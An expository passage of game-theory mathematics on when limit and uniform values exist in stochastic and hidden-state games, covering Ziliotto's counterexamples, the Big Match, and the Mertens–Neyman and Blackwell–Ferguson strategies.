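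### Three questions and their answers

Vigeral ended the 2013 paper with three questions about weaker conditions that might still ensure a limit.

The limit can fail to exist even when each state is controlled by a single player, as the crossing game shows. Bolte and colleagues proved that the limit does exist in such games if the transitions are definable and the payoffs are bounded and definable.

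Another was whether it is enough for one player to have finitely many actions. If the adversary sees each action before responding, as in an infra-MDP, the finite-maximum proof in the last section shows that finitely many actions for the agent are enough. With simultaneous moves they are not, by an example of Sorin and Vigeral. In *Low*, their agent faces the same problem as the captain in the blockaded harbour. Both sides choose whether to go, the system crosses to *High* if exactly one does, and it falls into *Zero* if both do. The chance that a visit ends badly is √λ. In *High* the adversary alone chooses, and for a small number j the system

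- crosses back to *Low* with probability √j · (2 + sin(ln(−ln j))),
- settles in *One* with probability j.

The adversary does best with j close to λ, so a visit to *High* ends in the agent's favour with a probability of about

2√λ / (2 + sin(ln(−ln λ))).

The ratio of the two chances does not converge, and the agent's value keeps oscillating between 2/5 and 2/3. This agent has only two actions, but because it has to randomise, it again has infinitely many policies. The limit again exists if the data are definable and one side has finitely many actions, even when both sides move simultaneously.

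The remaining question was whether the limit exists in simultaneous games where both sides have infinitely many actions and finitely many polynomial conditions define the payoffs and transitions. Vigeral still listed the general case as open in 2017. It is difficult because each side may need to randomise over infinitely many actions, and a formula with finitely many variables cannot describe such a strategy directly. When the payoffs and transitions are sums of products, with one factor depending on each player's action, mixtures of finitely many actions are enough and the limit exists.

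Without that structure, the values can leave the class of functions that polynomials define. Bolte and colleagues give a game with one absorbing state, whose payoffs and transition probabilities are ratios of polynomials. Its discounted value from the other state is

λ(e^((1−λ)/2) − 1)/(1 − λ).

The exponential appears even though the rules of the game don't contain one. This value still tends to 0, and the exponential belongs to a larger o-minimal structure. Bolte and colleagues leave open whether some larger o-minimal structure always contains the one-step map of a definable game.

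### Are infinitely fine menus realistic?

The missing limit is in one sense an artefact of the model, because an oscillation that never stops requires structure at arbitrarily small scales. No physical agent can set α to every power of ¼, and a credal set described by an ordinary formula is almost certainly definable.

If the agent has only finitely many moves, the limit exists, but the value can still oscillate until the game is extremely long. Suppose the agent's smallest positive α in the crossing game is 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million, and the adversary can still pick any β. The value keeps swinging between roughly 4/9 and ½ until the expected length reaches about 16¹⁰ days, or a trillion. Beyond that point, √λ is smaller than any positive α the agent can choose. Each visit to *Low* still ends badly with a probability of at least 4⁻¹⁰, while the chance of a good ending in *High* keeps falling,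 so the value tends to 0. That limit is no guide to the value of any game shorter than a trillion days.

A limit on the adversary's precision changes the answer again. If both sides have a smallest positive move, the limit value is approximately

β / (α + β),

where α and β are those smallest moves. If the adversary's is half the size of the agent's, the limit is about 1/3, and if it is twice the size, about 2/3. In shorter games neither side has any use for its smallest move, yet the limit depends on nothing else.

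This sensitivity arises only if the system can go back and forth and both sides can make a crossing as safe as they like by slowing down. Many systems do not allow that. A natural restriction is that every transition from one state to another has a probability of either 0 or at least some fixed ε, whatever the two sides do. Vigeral singled out this class for future work in 2017 because it includes both finite games and games in which every state can follow every other, and the known proofs for these two cases have little in common. Where slower crossings keep getting safer, the discounted values over the relevant horizons describe the agent's power better than the limit does, even when the limit exists.

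## When the state is hidden or there are infinitely many states

The proofs so far assume that the agent sees the current state, but a captain in thick fog may not know whether the boat has reached harbour. An agent that can't see the state must act on its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each state given everything it has seen and done. Even with only two states, there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

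### Beliefs as states

Suppose the captain knows the ship is at sea and heads back, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The next day, the captain hears the harbour bell with probability 0.9 if the ship is in harbour and 0.2 if it is still at sea. By Bayes' rule, if the captain hears the bell, the probability of being in harbour rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. If not, it falls to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23. Heading back therefore leads from one belief to one of two others, with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31.

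In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives signals instead of seeing the state. A *hidden stochastic game* adds an adversary, and both sides see all past actions and the same signals. They therefore hold the same belief about the state, so we can treat that belief as the state of an ordinary, fully observed game with the same values. The payoff at a belief is the expected payoff under it, and for each γ below 1 the discounted value still solves the usual equation.

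The difficulty arises as γ tends to 1, because the proofs for finitely many states no longer apply. Blackwell's argument requires finitely many stationary policies, but there are now infinitely many, since a policy assigns an action to each of infinitely many beliefs. Bewley and Kohlberg's proof requires finitely many unknowns, and the periodic-orbit theorem requires payoff functions that are finite lists of numbers.

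### Chance without an adversary

Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2002 that a single agent still has a limit value, and even a uniform value, in every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and signals. Their proof uses randomised strategies, and they asked whether the agent needs to randomise. Venel and Ziliotto showed in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) that it does not.

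The limit exists because small differences in belief have small effects, however long the horizon. For a fixed plan that says what to do after each sequence of signals, the average payoff from a belief b is the average of the plan's payoffs from the individual states, weighted by b. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing b with another belief b′ changes the plan's average payoff by at most the sum of |b(s) − b′(s)| over all states s.

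With this bound, we can reuse the short proof from the finite-state case, which shows that any two limit points v and w of the discounted values are equal. That proof was for an adversary acting alone, so the inequalities reverse for an agent acting alone. The occupancy measures are now distributions over beliefs and converge to some distribution d. The only new requirement is that w be continuous, so that its expected value under the occupancy measures tends to its expected value under d. w is continuous because the bound is the same for every γ.

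We may still be unable to compute the limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate it for every *blind* decision process, in which the agent receives no signals. When the agent sees the state, linear programming finds the limit exactly.

### Infinite state sets in full view

With infinitely many states, the limit can fail to exist even if the agent sees the state and has no choices. Suppose the state is a positive integer that increases by one each day. The payoff is 1 until day 1,000, then 0 until day 1,000,000, then 1 until day 1,000,000,000, and so on. The discounted average payoff swings forever between less than 0.01 and more than 0.99. Because the agent has no choices, the known-date average is the same sum, so it has no limit either. The proof of Kosoy's Claim 2 therefore needs the assumption of finitely many states.

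Requiring the state set to be compact does not help, because we can label each state with the whole sequence of payoffs still to come, and the possible sequences form a compact set on which the payoff and the daily step are continuous. Two sequences that agree for the next million days count as close even if they differ completely after that, so the daily step can move nearby states far apart. Renault (2008), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, proved that the limit exists for a single agent under three conditions that rule this out. The agent must be able to match any move from one state with a move from a nearby state that leaves the two no further apart. The payoffs must be uniformly continuous, and finitely many balls of any given size must cover the state set.

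Without that condition, the limit can exist but depend on how we weight the days. In an example from the same paper, the agent chooses a speed y between 0 and 1 on the first day. It then moves a distance y each day from position 0 towards position 1. The payoff is 1 between positions 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 below 1/4 and above 3/4.

- If n days count equally, the agent can choose the speed that brings it to 2/3 on the last day. It then spends half its time where the payoff is 1, so its average is at least 1/2.
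- With discounting, let x be the weight that remains when the agent reaches position 1/4. Even if the payoff were 1 all the way from 1/4 to 3/4, a patient agent would get only about x − x³, which is never more than 0.385.

The discounted average is lower because the agent doesn't know when the game will end, and the game may stop while the agent is still on its way. Renault cites a theorem by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin that the two limits must agree if either type of value converges uniformly over all starting states. In this example neither converges uniformly, because the slower the agent moves, the longer the horizon must be before its average approaches its limit of 0.

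### Ziliotto's hidden-state game

In a hidden stochastic game, the values are as smooth in the belief as in a POMDP. This smoothness ensures that they have at least one limit point as γ tends to 1, but with an adversary they may have more than one, in which case they do not converge.

Jean-François Mertens had conjectured otherwise in 1986. He considered zero-sum games with finitely many states, actions and signals, and proposed that:

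- the discounted values and the n-day averages always converge to the same limit
- if one player observes everything the other observes, this limit is the most that the better-informed player can guarantee in long games.

In *Zero-sum repeated games*, Ziliotto (2016) disproved both conjectures with a single game. It has seven states, and each player has two actions and receives one of two signals. Both players have the same information, which meets the condition in the conjecture about better-informed players. They always know the current payoff, and at any time only one of them can influence the next state.

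This game has the same structure as the crossing game in the last section, with the agent trying to leave *Low* and the adversary trying to leave *High*. Each day, the player in control either waits or jumps. Whether a jump is safe depends on a hidden part of the state.

| State | Payoff | In control | Waiting, after a good signal | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Low*, unsafe | 0 | agent | unsafe or safe, ½ each | *Zero* |
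| *Low*, safe | 0 | agent | safe | *High*, unsafe |
| *High*, unsafe | 1 | adversary | halfway | *One* |
| *High*, halfway | 1 | adversary | unsafe ¼, safe ¾ | *One* |
| *High*, safe | 1 | adversary | safe | *Low*, unsafe |

The other two states, *Zero* and *One*, are the same as before. A player who waits gets a good signal with probability ½. Otherwise the signal is bad and the state becomes unsafe.

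Suppose that the system has just arrived in *Low*. Jumping at once would certainly fail. Each good signal halves the probability that the state is still unsafe, so after n good signals in a row the risk of jumping is 2⁻ⁿ. One bad signal puts the risk back to 1. A run of n good signals takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ days on average, so halving the risk roughly doubles the wait. If the game stops each day with probability λ = 1 − γ, and the agent jumps once the risk has fallen to r, the visit ends badly with a probability of about

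2λ/r + r.

This is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it equals 2√(2λ). The best r does not depend on what the adversary does, because the agent's prospects after a successful jump only multiply its payoff by a constant.

But the agent cannot choose just any value of r. Its belief changes in steps, so the only risks available are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The adversary has even fewer options, because a good signal moves the state from unsafe only to halfway, where jumping is just as dangerous. Its risk therefore falls only with every second good signal, from 1 to ¼ to 1/16.

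- If λ = 2⁻⁴ᵐ⁻¹ for a whole number m, then √(2λ) = 4⁻ᵐ. Both sides can use this risk, and the value tends to ½ as m grows.
- If λ = 2⁻⁴ᵐ⁻³, then √(2λ) is half as large. The agent can still use it, but the adversary must accept a risk that is twice or half the best one. A visit to *High* then goes against the adversary with a probability of about 2.5√(2λ), and the value tends to 2.5/4.5 = 5/9.

Both families of λ tend to 0, so the discounted value has no limit. If we treat beliefs as states, this game is an infra-MDP in which the agent has two actions and each credal set has at most two corners. With finitely many states, those conditions would guarantee a limit.

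In the crossing game, the oscillation required a player who could choose from infinitely many tiny probabilities. Here the players need only count good signals. When the expected length is a million days, the agent has to count to nine or ten to choose the best risk. The oscillation still depends on the risk being able to fall without limit. If a safe state in *Low* became unsafe with a small probability η after each good signal, the agent's risk could never fall below about 2η. With a similar lower bound for the adversary, the value would converge once √(2λ) was far below both bounds.

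Ziliotto also shows that the limit can fail to exist without outside signals. In a variant where the players see only each other's past actions, both toss a coin on each day of waiting, and whether the coins match serves as the signal. Neither player can bias this signal if the other tosses fairly. The limit also fails to exist in a game where the adversary sees the state and the agent does not. The n-day averages also fail to converge in a larger version of the original game with more intermediate states.

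### A calculation with two families

Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, simplify the game to six states by removing the halfway state. On the agent's side, a good signal has probability α and multiplies the risk by α, while a bad signal resets the risk to 1. The adversary's side follows the same rule with β in place of α.

Take α = ¼ and β = 1/16. The agent can then use risks of 1, ¼, 1/16 and so on, and the adversary can use every second one of these. Getting the risk down to r takes about 4/(3r) days for the agent and 16/(15r) days for the adversary. A visit therefore ends badly for the player in control with a probability of about

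- r + 4λ/(3r) for the agent
- r + 16λ/(15r) for the adversary.

Let λ = ¾ · 16⁻ᵏ for a whole number k. The agent's best risk is then r = 4⁻ᵏ, and the total is 2 · 4⁻ᵏ.

If k is even, the adversary can use the same risk, and its total is 1.8 · 4⁻ᵏ. As in the crossing game, the value tends to the adversary's total divided by the sum of the two totals, which is 1.8/3.8 = 9/19, or about 0.47.

If k is odd, the adversary cannot use a risk of 4⁻ᵏ. A risk four times as large gives a total of 4.2 · 4⁻ᵏ, and a risk a quarter as large gives 3.45 · 4⁻ᵏ. The adversary chooses the smaller risk, and the value tends to 3.45/5.45 = 69/109, or about 0.63.

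Renault and Ziliotto also give an exact formula for the value, which yields the following figures when play begins in *High*, unsafe:

| k | Expected length 1/λ, in days | Agent's risk | Adversary's risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 341 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 5,461 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 87,381 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 1,398,101 | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 | 0.633 |

Other choices of α and β produce much larger swings. If α = 1/n and β = 1/(n + 1) for a large n, the value oscillates between nearly 0 and nearly 1. For both the agent and the adversary, neighbouring risks then differ by a factor of about n. Because α and β are slightly different, the alignment between the two sets of risks changes as λ falls. At some values of λ only the agent has a nearly ideal risk available, and at others only the adversary does.

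### Where the limit survives

Some hidden stochastic games do have a limit. Xavier Venel proved this for blind games in which the order in which the players use pairs of actions does not matter. More recent results concern games in which the effect of the starting point fades over time.

In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) require beliefs from different starting points to keep coming together. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of days m and a probability δ > 0 that work whatever strategies the two sides use. This means that, for each pair of strategies, there is a single target belief such that, from any starting belief, the belief after m days is within ε of the target with probability at least δ.

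Under this condition the game has a uniform value, which is the same for every starting belief. The proof replaces the continuum of beliefs with a finite grid and tracks recent actions and signals, which produces an ordinary finite game with a uniform value. Beliefs in the two games repeatedly come close and then stay close for long stretches, so the average payoffs are nearly equal over any long horizon. If m and δ are computable from ε, an algorithm can use the finite game to approximate the value to any desired accuracy. But no algorithm can decide in every such game whether the value exceeds a given number.

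The condition holds if every state can follow every other state under every pair of actions and every signal. It also holds in *ergodic* blind games, where the starting state's influence on the belief fades whatever the players do. To make a blind game ergodic, it is enough that, for each pair of actions, there is at least one state that can follow every state. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) had already proved that ergodic blind games have a uniform value. This result does not extend to games with signals, because Chatterjee and colleagues adapt Ziliotto's construction to obtain a game that satisfies the natural extension of ergodicity but has no uniform value.

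These conditions exclude many games. Ziliotto's game fails the Doeblin condition because a system in *Zero* or *One* stays there forever, so beliefs that start at the two states never converge. The captain's boat also fails it, because a wreck is permanent. Games that meet the condition have a limit partly because mistakes in them have no lasting consequences.

Another way to restore the limit is to let the players act more often. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (Novikov, 2024) studies games in which the players act at times 0, h, 2h and so on, and in which the payoffs per stage and the probabilities of leaving a state are proportional to h. When the players see the state, earlier work by Abraham Neyman implies that the limit value exists for h = 1 exactly when it exists as h goes to 0, and that the two limits are equal. Novikov shows that this equivalence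 can fail when the state is hidden. One game, similar to Ziliotto's, has no limit value at h = 1 but has one if h is sent to 0 before λ.

The proof splits the game into two halves, and within each half the players learn nothing more about the state. Each stage then changes the belief only by an amount proportional to h, so the gaps between the available risks probably close as h shrinks. Novikov (2024) proves in *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* that the values of any finite blind game converge as h tends to 0, and that their limit is the unique solution of a partial differential equation, in a sense that allows for kinks. For Novikov's game, we can therefore remove the oscillation by letting the players act often enough, without changing the states, the actions or what the players can observe.

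## Guaranteeing the limit without knowing the horizon

If the limit value is 0.5, then for every small λ the agent has some strategy that guarantees about 0.5. But the agent may need a different strategy for each λ, which is a problem if it doesn't know how long the game will last.

The example in which the agent picks its speed on the first day shows how much not knowing the horizon can matter. An agent that knows the number of days can always average at least 1/2. But every positive speed eventually carries the agent past the stretch that gives rewards, and at speed 0 it never gets there. Over a long enough horizon, each speed gives an average close to 0, so an agent that doesn't know the number of days can't guarantee any positive average.

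### One strategy for all long horizons

The *uniform value* is a number v such that, for every ε > 0, there is a number of days n₀ and

- the agent has one strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v − ε over n days, for every n ≥ n₀
- the adversary has one strategy that holds the agent to at most v + ε over n days, for every n ≥ n₀.

A game has at most one uniform value. Renault notes that if a game has one, the limit value exists and equals the uniform value, and the same strategies also work for every λ close enough to 0.

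In an infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent's half of this is easy because the agent needs to consider only finitely many policies. One of them must be optimal for a sequence of λ tending to 0. By the finite-maximum proof, the amount this policy guarantees converges, so its limit must be the limit value. The agent can therefore guarantee nearly the limit value by following this one policy for any small λ.

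A fixed policy can also be enough when both sides move at once. Without knowing λ, the captain in the blockaded harbour can sail with probability 1 per cent every night. This guarantees 0.50 at λ = 0.01, 0.91 at λ = 0.001, and 0.99 at λ = 0.0001 and below. A smaller probability of sailing gets closer to the limit of 1 but takes longer.

### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced a game in 1957 in which no fixed policy works. Each day the opponent picks 0 or 1, and the agent guesses which. The agent gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Play continues as long as the agent guesses 0. The first time it guesses 1, it gets that day's payoff every day from then on.

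| | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses 1 | 1 a day for ever | 0 a day for ever |
| Agent guesses 0 | 0 today, play continues | 1 today, play continues |

Game theorists call this the *Big Match*. Let q be the probability that the agent guesses 1 today, and v the discounted value. The best q makes the opponent's two picks equally good, so

q + (1 − q)γv = (1 − q)(λ + γv) = v.

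The solution is q = λ/(1 + λ) and v = 1/2. The value is 1/2 for every λ and for every fixed number of days, so the limit is also 1/2. The opponent doesn't need to know the horizon either, because tossing a fair coin every day holds the agent to 1/2 over any horizon.

The agent needs to know the horizon. An agent that prepares for λ = 0.01 guesses 1 with probability 1/101 each day. If λ is really 0.0001, an opponent that always picks 0 holds this agent to a payoff of about 0.01. In the long run, an opponent can do the same to any stationary strategy, which guesses 1 with a fixed probability q each day. If q is positive, the opponent always picks 0, and the agent sooner or later guesses 1 and gets 0 from then on. If q is zero, the opponent always picks 1, and the agent gets 0 every day.

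Letting the probability depend on the day doesn't help. Let qₜ be the probability of guessing 1 on day t, if play is still going on.

- If the qₜ add up to infinity, the agent is certain to guess 1 eventually. The opponent always picks 0, and the long-run average is 0.
- If they have a finite sum, there is a date after which the agent will probably never guess 1. The opponent picks 0 until that date and 1 afterwards, and the long-run average is again close to 0.

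The agent must therefore react to what the opponent has done. It would not have to if the opponent could not adapt. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) points out that an agent that tosses a coin for its first guess and always guesses 0 after that gets exactly 1/2 against any opponent that picks with the same probabilities every day.

### Keeping score

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that works in 1968. The agent fixes a positive whole number M and keeps a score m, the number of days on which the opponent has picked 0 minus the number on which it has picked 1. Each day it guesses 1 with probability

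1/(m + M + 1)².

If the opponent has mostly picked 0, the agent has earned a lot by guessing 0 and takes very little risk. If the opponent has mostly picked 1, the agent has earned little and guesses 1 more often. When m = −M, it always guesses 1, so the score never falls below −M while play continues.

Whatever the opponent does, the average payoff over n days is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

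With M = 9 and n = 900, this is 0.45 − 0.005 = 0.445. Renault's proof has two steps, one for each term.

The second term comes from the days before the agent guesses 1, when it earns a point each time the opponent picks 0. Because m never falls below −M, the agent's total over these days is at least half a point per day, minus M/2 points overall. Averaged over n days, the shortfall is at most M/(2n).

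We can now count each of these days as worth exactly 1/2 and ask what the agent expects on any given day. The claimed guarantee is c(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). If M = 9, the agent guesses 1 on the first day with probability 1/100.

- If the opponent picks 1, the agent wins for ever with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is in the position of an agent that starts with M = 8. It expects 0.01 + 0.99 · c(8) = 0.01 + 0.44 = 0.45.
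- If the opponent picks 0, the agent loses for ever with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is in the position of an agent that starts with M = 10. It expects 0.99 · c(10) = 0.45.

Both results equal c(9), and the same identity holds for every M, so the guarantee carries over from one day to the next by induction. The opponent can't do better by watching the agent, because as long as play continues, it has seen only zeros.

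A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to do so. The table gives the guarantee, with 0 where the formula is negative.

| Days | M = 9 | M = 99 | M = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.445 | 0.440 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.450 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.499 |

An agent that knows the number of days can guarantee exactly 1/2, even if there is only one day. With this formula, an agent that doesn't know the number is guaranteed 0.49 only after about 9,900 days, and 0.499 only after about a million.

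The score can take about as many values as there have been days, so the agent needs more and more memory to store it. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) proves that in any game with finitely many states and moves, a number of memory states that grows like log n is enough for n days, even if the opponent can see the agent's memory. The agent has to update its memory partly at random. In the Big Match, no fixed number of visible memory states can guarantee more than 0, even if the agent also has a calendar. If the agent has a calendar and can hide its memory, a fixed number is enough.

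### Payoffs that depend on actions

An ambidistribution assigns payoffs to states, but in the Big Match the payoff depends on the guess and the pick, so we let the state record the last payoff. The game then has four states. In *Right* and *Wrong*, play continues, and the previous guess was right or wrong respectively. *One* and *Zero* are absorbing. The goal u is 1 in *Right* and *One*, and 0 in the other two.

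Every payoff now arrives a day late, which changes the discounted value slightly, to (1 + λ)/2 from *Right* and (1 − λ)/2 from *Wrong*. Both tend to 1/2 as λ tends to 0. The agent can also keep score from the states, because after it guesses 0 the new state reveals the opponent's pick. The same method works for any game with finitely many states and moves, by making a copy of each state for every payoff that could have come just before it.

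We can write the Big Match as an infra-MDP by treating each probability q as an action. The credal set for q contains two distributions, one for each pick, and their mixtures. There are infinitely many actions, so the argument for finitely many policies doesn't apply. Every stationary policy has a limit of 0, although the best policy for each λ guarantees about 1/2.

### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

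Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and moves has a uniform value. Their strategy uses a fictitious discount rate λₜ, which need not be related to the true one. On day t the agent plays an optimal stationary strategy for λₜ. It then lowers the rate after good payoffs, which makes it play more patiently, and raises the rate after poor ones, which makes it give more weight to the near future.

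The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy already has this form. It guesses 1 with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², which is optimal in the Big Match for the discount rate 1/((m + M + 1)² − 1). This rate falls as the score rises.

In general, let v(s; λ) be the discounted value at state s for the rate λ, which we can think of as the agent's prospects there. Let gₜ be the payoff on day t, between 0 and 1, and sₜ the state. The agent keeps a score dₜ and updates it by the rule

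dₜ₊₁ = max( d₁, dₜ + gₜ − v(sₜ₊₁; λₜ) + 4ε ).

The score rises when the payoff exceeds the agent's prospects. It also gets a small bonus of 4ε a day and never falls below its starting level. The score is a decreasing function of the rate, dₜ = D(λₜ), so a high score means a low rate.

Renault's version of the proof, as Renault sets it out, begins with what optimal play for λₜ ensures:

expected value of [ λₜgₜ + (1 − λₜ)v(sₜ₊₁; λₜ) ] ≥ v(sₜ; λₜ).

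Rearranging this shows that the agent's prospects can fall on average only if today's payoff exceeds them, and then by at most λₜ times the excess. A single good day therefore reduces them only a little, but a long run of good days might use them up. Adjusting the rate prevents this. Good days raise the score, which lowers the rate, so each further good day reduces the prospects by less. Let φ(λ) be the total reduction if the score rises from D(λ) to infinity. With a suitable D this total is finite, and the agent starts with a rate λ₁ for which φ(λ₁) < ε.

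Changing the rate creates another problem because it can change v(s; λ) even when the state stays the same. If the values kept moving as λ fell, the agent could lose a little at each adjustment, and these losses could add up without limit. Bewley and Kohlberg's fractional power series rules this out by showing that the total movement is finite. Mertens and Neyman can then choose D so that one day's adjustment changes the values by at most ελₜ.

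Now consider

Zₜ = v(sₜ; λₜ) − φ(λₜ),

the agent's prospects minus the most that future good days could still cost. The bonus of 4ε in the score more than covers the small errors, and the expected value of Zₜ rises by at least 2ελₜ on day t, given everything that has happened so far. This makes Zₜ a *submartingale*, a random quantity that never falls on average. Two things follow.

- On every day, the agent's expected prospects are at least v(s₁; λ₁) − ε.
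- Zₜ can't exceed 1, so the rates λₜ have an expected sum of at most 1/ε. The score is therefore at its lowest level, where the rate is λ₁, on at most 1/(ελ₁) days on average.

Except at that lowest level, the update rule makes each day's payoff equal to the agent's prospects plus the rise in the score minus 4ε. The score can't end lower than it began, so the average payoff is at least the average prospects minus about 4ε. The effect of days at the lowest level shrinks as the horizon grows. With all the errors added up, the agent gets within 8ε of the limit value over every long enough horizon.

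The opponent can use the same strategy with the payoffs reversed. Hansen and colleagues add that the strategy also gives the agent a stronger guarantee. Even if the average payoff fluctuates for ever, the expected value of the lowest level it keeps returning to is within a small error of the uniform value.

The proof uses the game's finiteness only to bound the total movement of the discounted values. Ziliotto (2016) notes in *Tauberian theorems for general iterations of operators* that such a bound gives a uniform value in infinite games too. This result covers infra-MDPs with finitely many states and definable credal sets, because their discounted values change direction only finitely often.

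### When the agent knows the weights

An agent that knows the horizon can use a much simpler strategy, which depends only on the state and the date. On day t of n, it plays optimally for the discount rate 1/(n − t + 1), which is that day's share of the days left. In the Big Match with 100 days, this means guessing 1 with probability 1/101 on the first day and 1/2 on the last.

Ziliotto proves that this strategy is nearly optimal over long horizons in every game with finitely many states and moves. It also works for other decreasing weights, if the agent uses each day's weight divided by the total weight from that day on.

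Ragel and Ziliotto (2024), in *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon*, prove that both players have nearly optimal strategies, depending only on state and date, that together keep the expected average payoff close to the limit value after any given fraction of a long game. So when the opponent also plays suitably, a patient agent never has to accept poor payoffs at first to reach a better position. The proof updates the discount rate only at the start of each block of days. The blocks have to be short compared with the whole game, or the rate falls out of date, but there can't be too many of them, because each adds a small error.

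### Does the form of weighting matter?

So far we have moved freely between discounting and equal weights. *Tauberian theorems* give conditions under which this is valid. We have already seen two of them, Lehrer and Sorin's theorem for a single agent and Ziliotto's extension of it to two players in *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015). If either the n-day values or the discounted values converge uniformly over all starting states, then both do, and to the same limit. With finitely many states, convergence at every state is always uniform.

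The proof in one direction is short. Suppose the n-day values converge, and let e be the largest difference between the n-day value and the discounted value at λ = 1/n. Compare the two games over their first εn days. The weights they give to these days differ by a total of order ε². After that, the n-day game becomes a slightly shorter game with nearly the same value, and the discounted game becomes a copy of itself. Since the later days have a weight of about 1 − ε,

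e ≤ (1 − ε)e + (a constant) · ε²,

so e is at most a constant times ε. As ε can be as small as we like, the difference tends to 0.

The theorem requires convergence at every starting state. Ziliotto constructs a game with a hidden state in which, from one starting state, the discounted values tend to 1/2 and the n-day values tend to a larger number. The opponent first chooses between two versions of the earlier hidden-state game, which give the agent an advantage at different values of λ. If λ is constant, the opponent can choose the version that gives the agent no advantage at that λ. Over n equal days, the time left keeps shrinking, so the agent can wait at a payoff of 1/2 until the time left gives it an advantage, which happens whichever version the opponent chose.

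If a game has a uniform value, the agent's strategy works for every decreasing sequence of weights whose first weight is small enough. In *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (Ziliotto, 2014), the reason is an identity. If day t has weight πₜ and payoff gₜ, then

Σ πₜgₜ = Σ n(πₙ − πₙ₊₁) · (average of the first n payoffs).

A decreasing weighting, such as discounting, is therefore a mixture of ordinary averages. If π₁ is small, short horizons contribute little to the mixture.

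A limit value alone doesn't ensure this. A one-player game in Ziliotto's 2016 paper is a counterexample. The agent waits m days at a payoff of 0 and then jumps. If the jump succeeds, the agent gets a payoff of 1 a day for m² days and then starts again. If it fails, the payoff is 0 for ever. The probability of failure starts at about 32 per cent and tends to 0 extremely slowly as m grows. If n days count equally and n is enormous, one jump after about n^(2/3) days is enough, so the value tends to 1. But decreasing weights can be spread over so many time scales that the agent needs many jumps, and the risks add up. Ziliotto uses such weights to show that the values need not converge, even though the first weight tends to 0. By the identity above, the game can't have a uniform value.

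Weights that go up and down can prevent the average from having a limit, even in finite games. When the system alternates between G and B, the average can be 0 or 1 depending on whether all the weight is on odd days or even days, however thinly it is spread. This can't happen if neighbouring days have similar weights. For a single agent in a finite MDP, the limit exists if the total change from day to day, Σ |πₜ₊₁ − πₜ|, tends to 0.

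With an adversary, that condition is too weak. Ziliotto gives a game with a good state with payoff 1, a bad state with payoff 0, and two absorbing states with payoffs 1 and 0. The agent can also hold the system in the good state by giving up that day's payoff. The limit value is 1/2. Another weighting counts only n³ blocks of n days, with weight 1/n⁴ on each counted day and n⁵ uncounted days between blocks. The total change in these weights is less than 2/n, but the value tends to 1 as n grows.

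- Between blocks, the agent has so much time that it can return from the bad state with a risk of only about 1/n⁴. It can then hold the system in the good state at no cost, because these payoffs don't count. Over all n³ gaps, the total risk is about 1/n.
- During a block, the opponent must try to leave the good state, and each attempt has a probability of 1/n² of fixing the payoff at 1 for ever. If it tries in a sizeable share of the n³ blocks, this is almost certain to happen.

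The condition that guarantees convergence depends on how fast the discounted value approaches its limit. If the difference shrinks like λˢ, the values converge whenever Σ |πₜ₊₁ˢ − πₜˢ| tends to 0. In this game s = 1/2, and Ziliotto shows that no larger exponent would guarantee convergence. The limit is therefore more sensitive to irregular weights when the discounted value converges slowly.

Even if all the days that count have equal weight, the agent has a problem if it doesn't know when they start. Suppose that in the Big Match some block of N days will count, but the agent doesn't know which. Let the opponent pick 1 with a small probability δ each day. Eventually it picks 1 on N days in a row by chance, and the agent can't tell whether the opponent has switched to picking 1 for good. If the agent keeps guessing 0, it earns nothing in that block. If it reacts to such runs by guessing 1,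 it will eventually do so against an opponent that hasn't switched, and will then lose for ever with probability 1 − δ. Ziliotto uses this to prove that no strategy guarantees more than 0 over every block of N days, however large N is. If the agent learns in advance which block counts, it can guarantee 1/2. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy succeeds only because the average starts on the first day, so earlier gains can make up for a bad run.

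### Unknown horizon, known goal

In a finite game, the limit of the discounted values is thus a better measure of power than its definition suggests, because for each goal u the agent can secure that amount, up to any small error, without knowing how long the game will last. The known-date limit doesn't have this property, as the example with G and B showed.

The strategy still depends on the goal. The agent in the Mertens–Neyman proof keeps track of its payoffs for its own goal and plays optimally for that goal every day. At the fork between L and R, the agent can guarantee 1 if it knows which one it wants to reach. If it has to choose before it learns which it wants, it can guarantee only 1/2, by tossing a coin. Not knowing the goal can reduce the guaranteed payoff by half or more, while not knowing the horizon doesn't reduce it in the limit.

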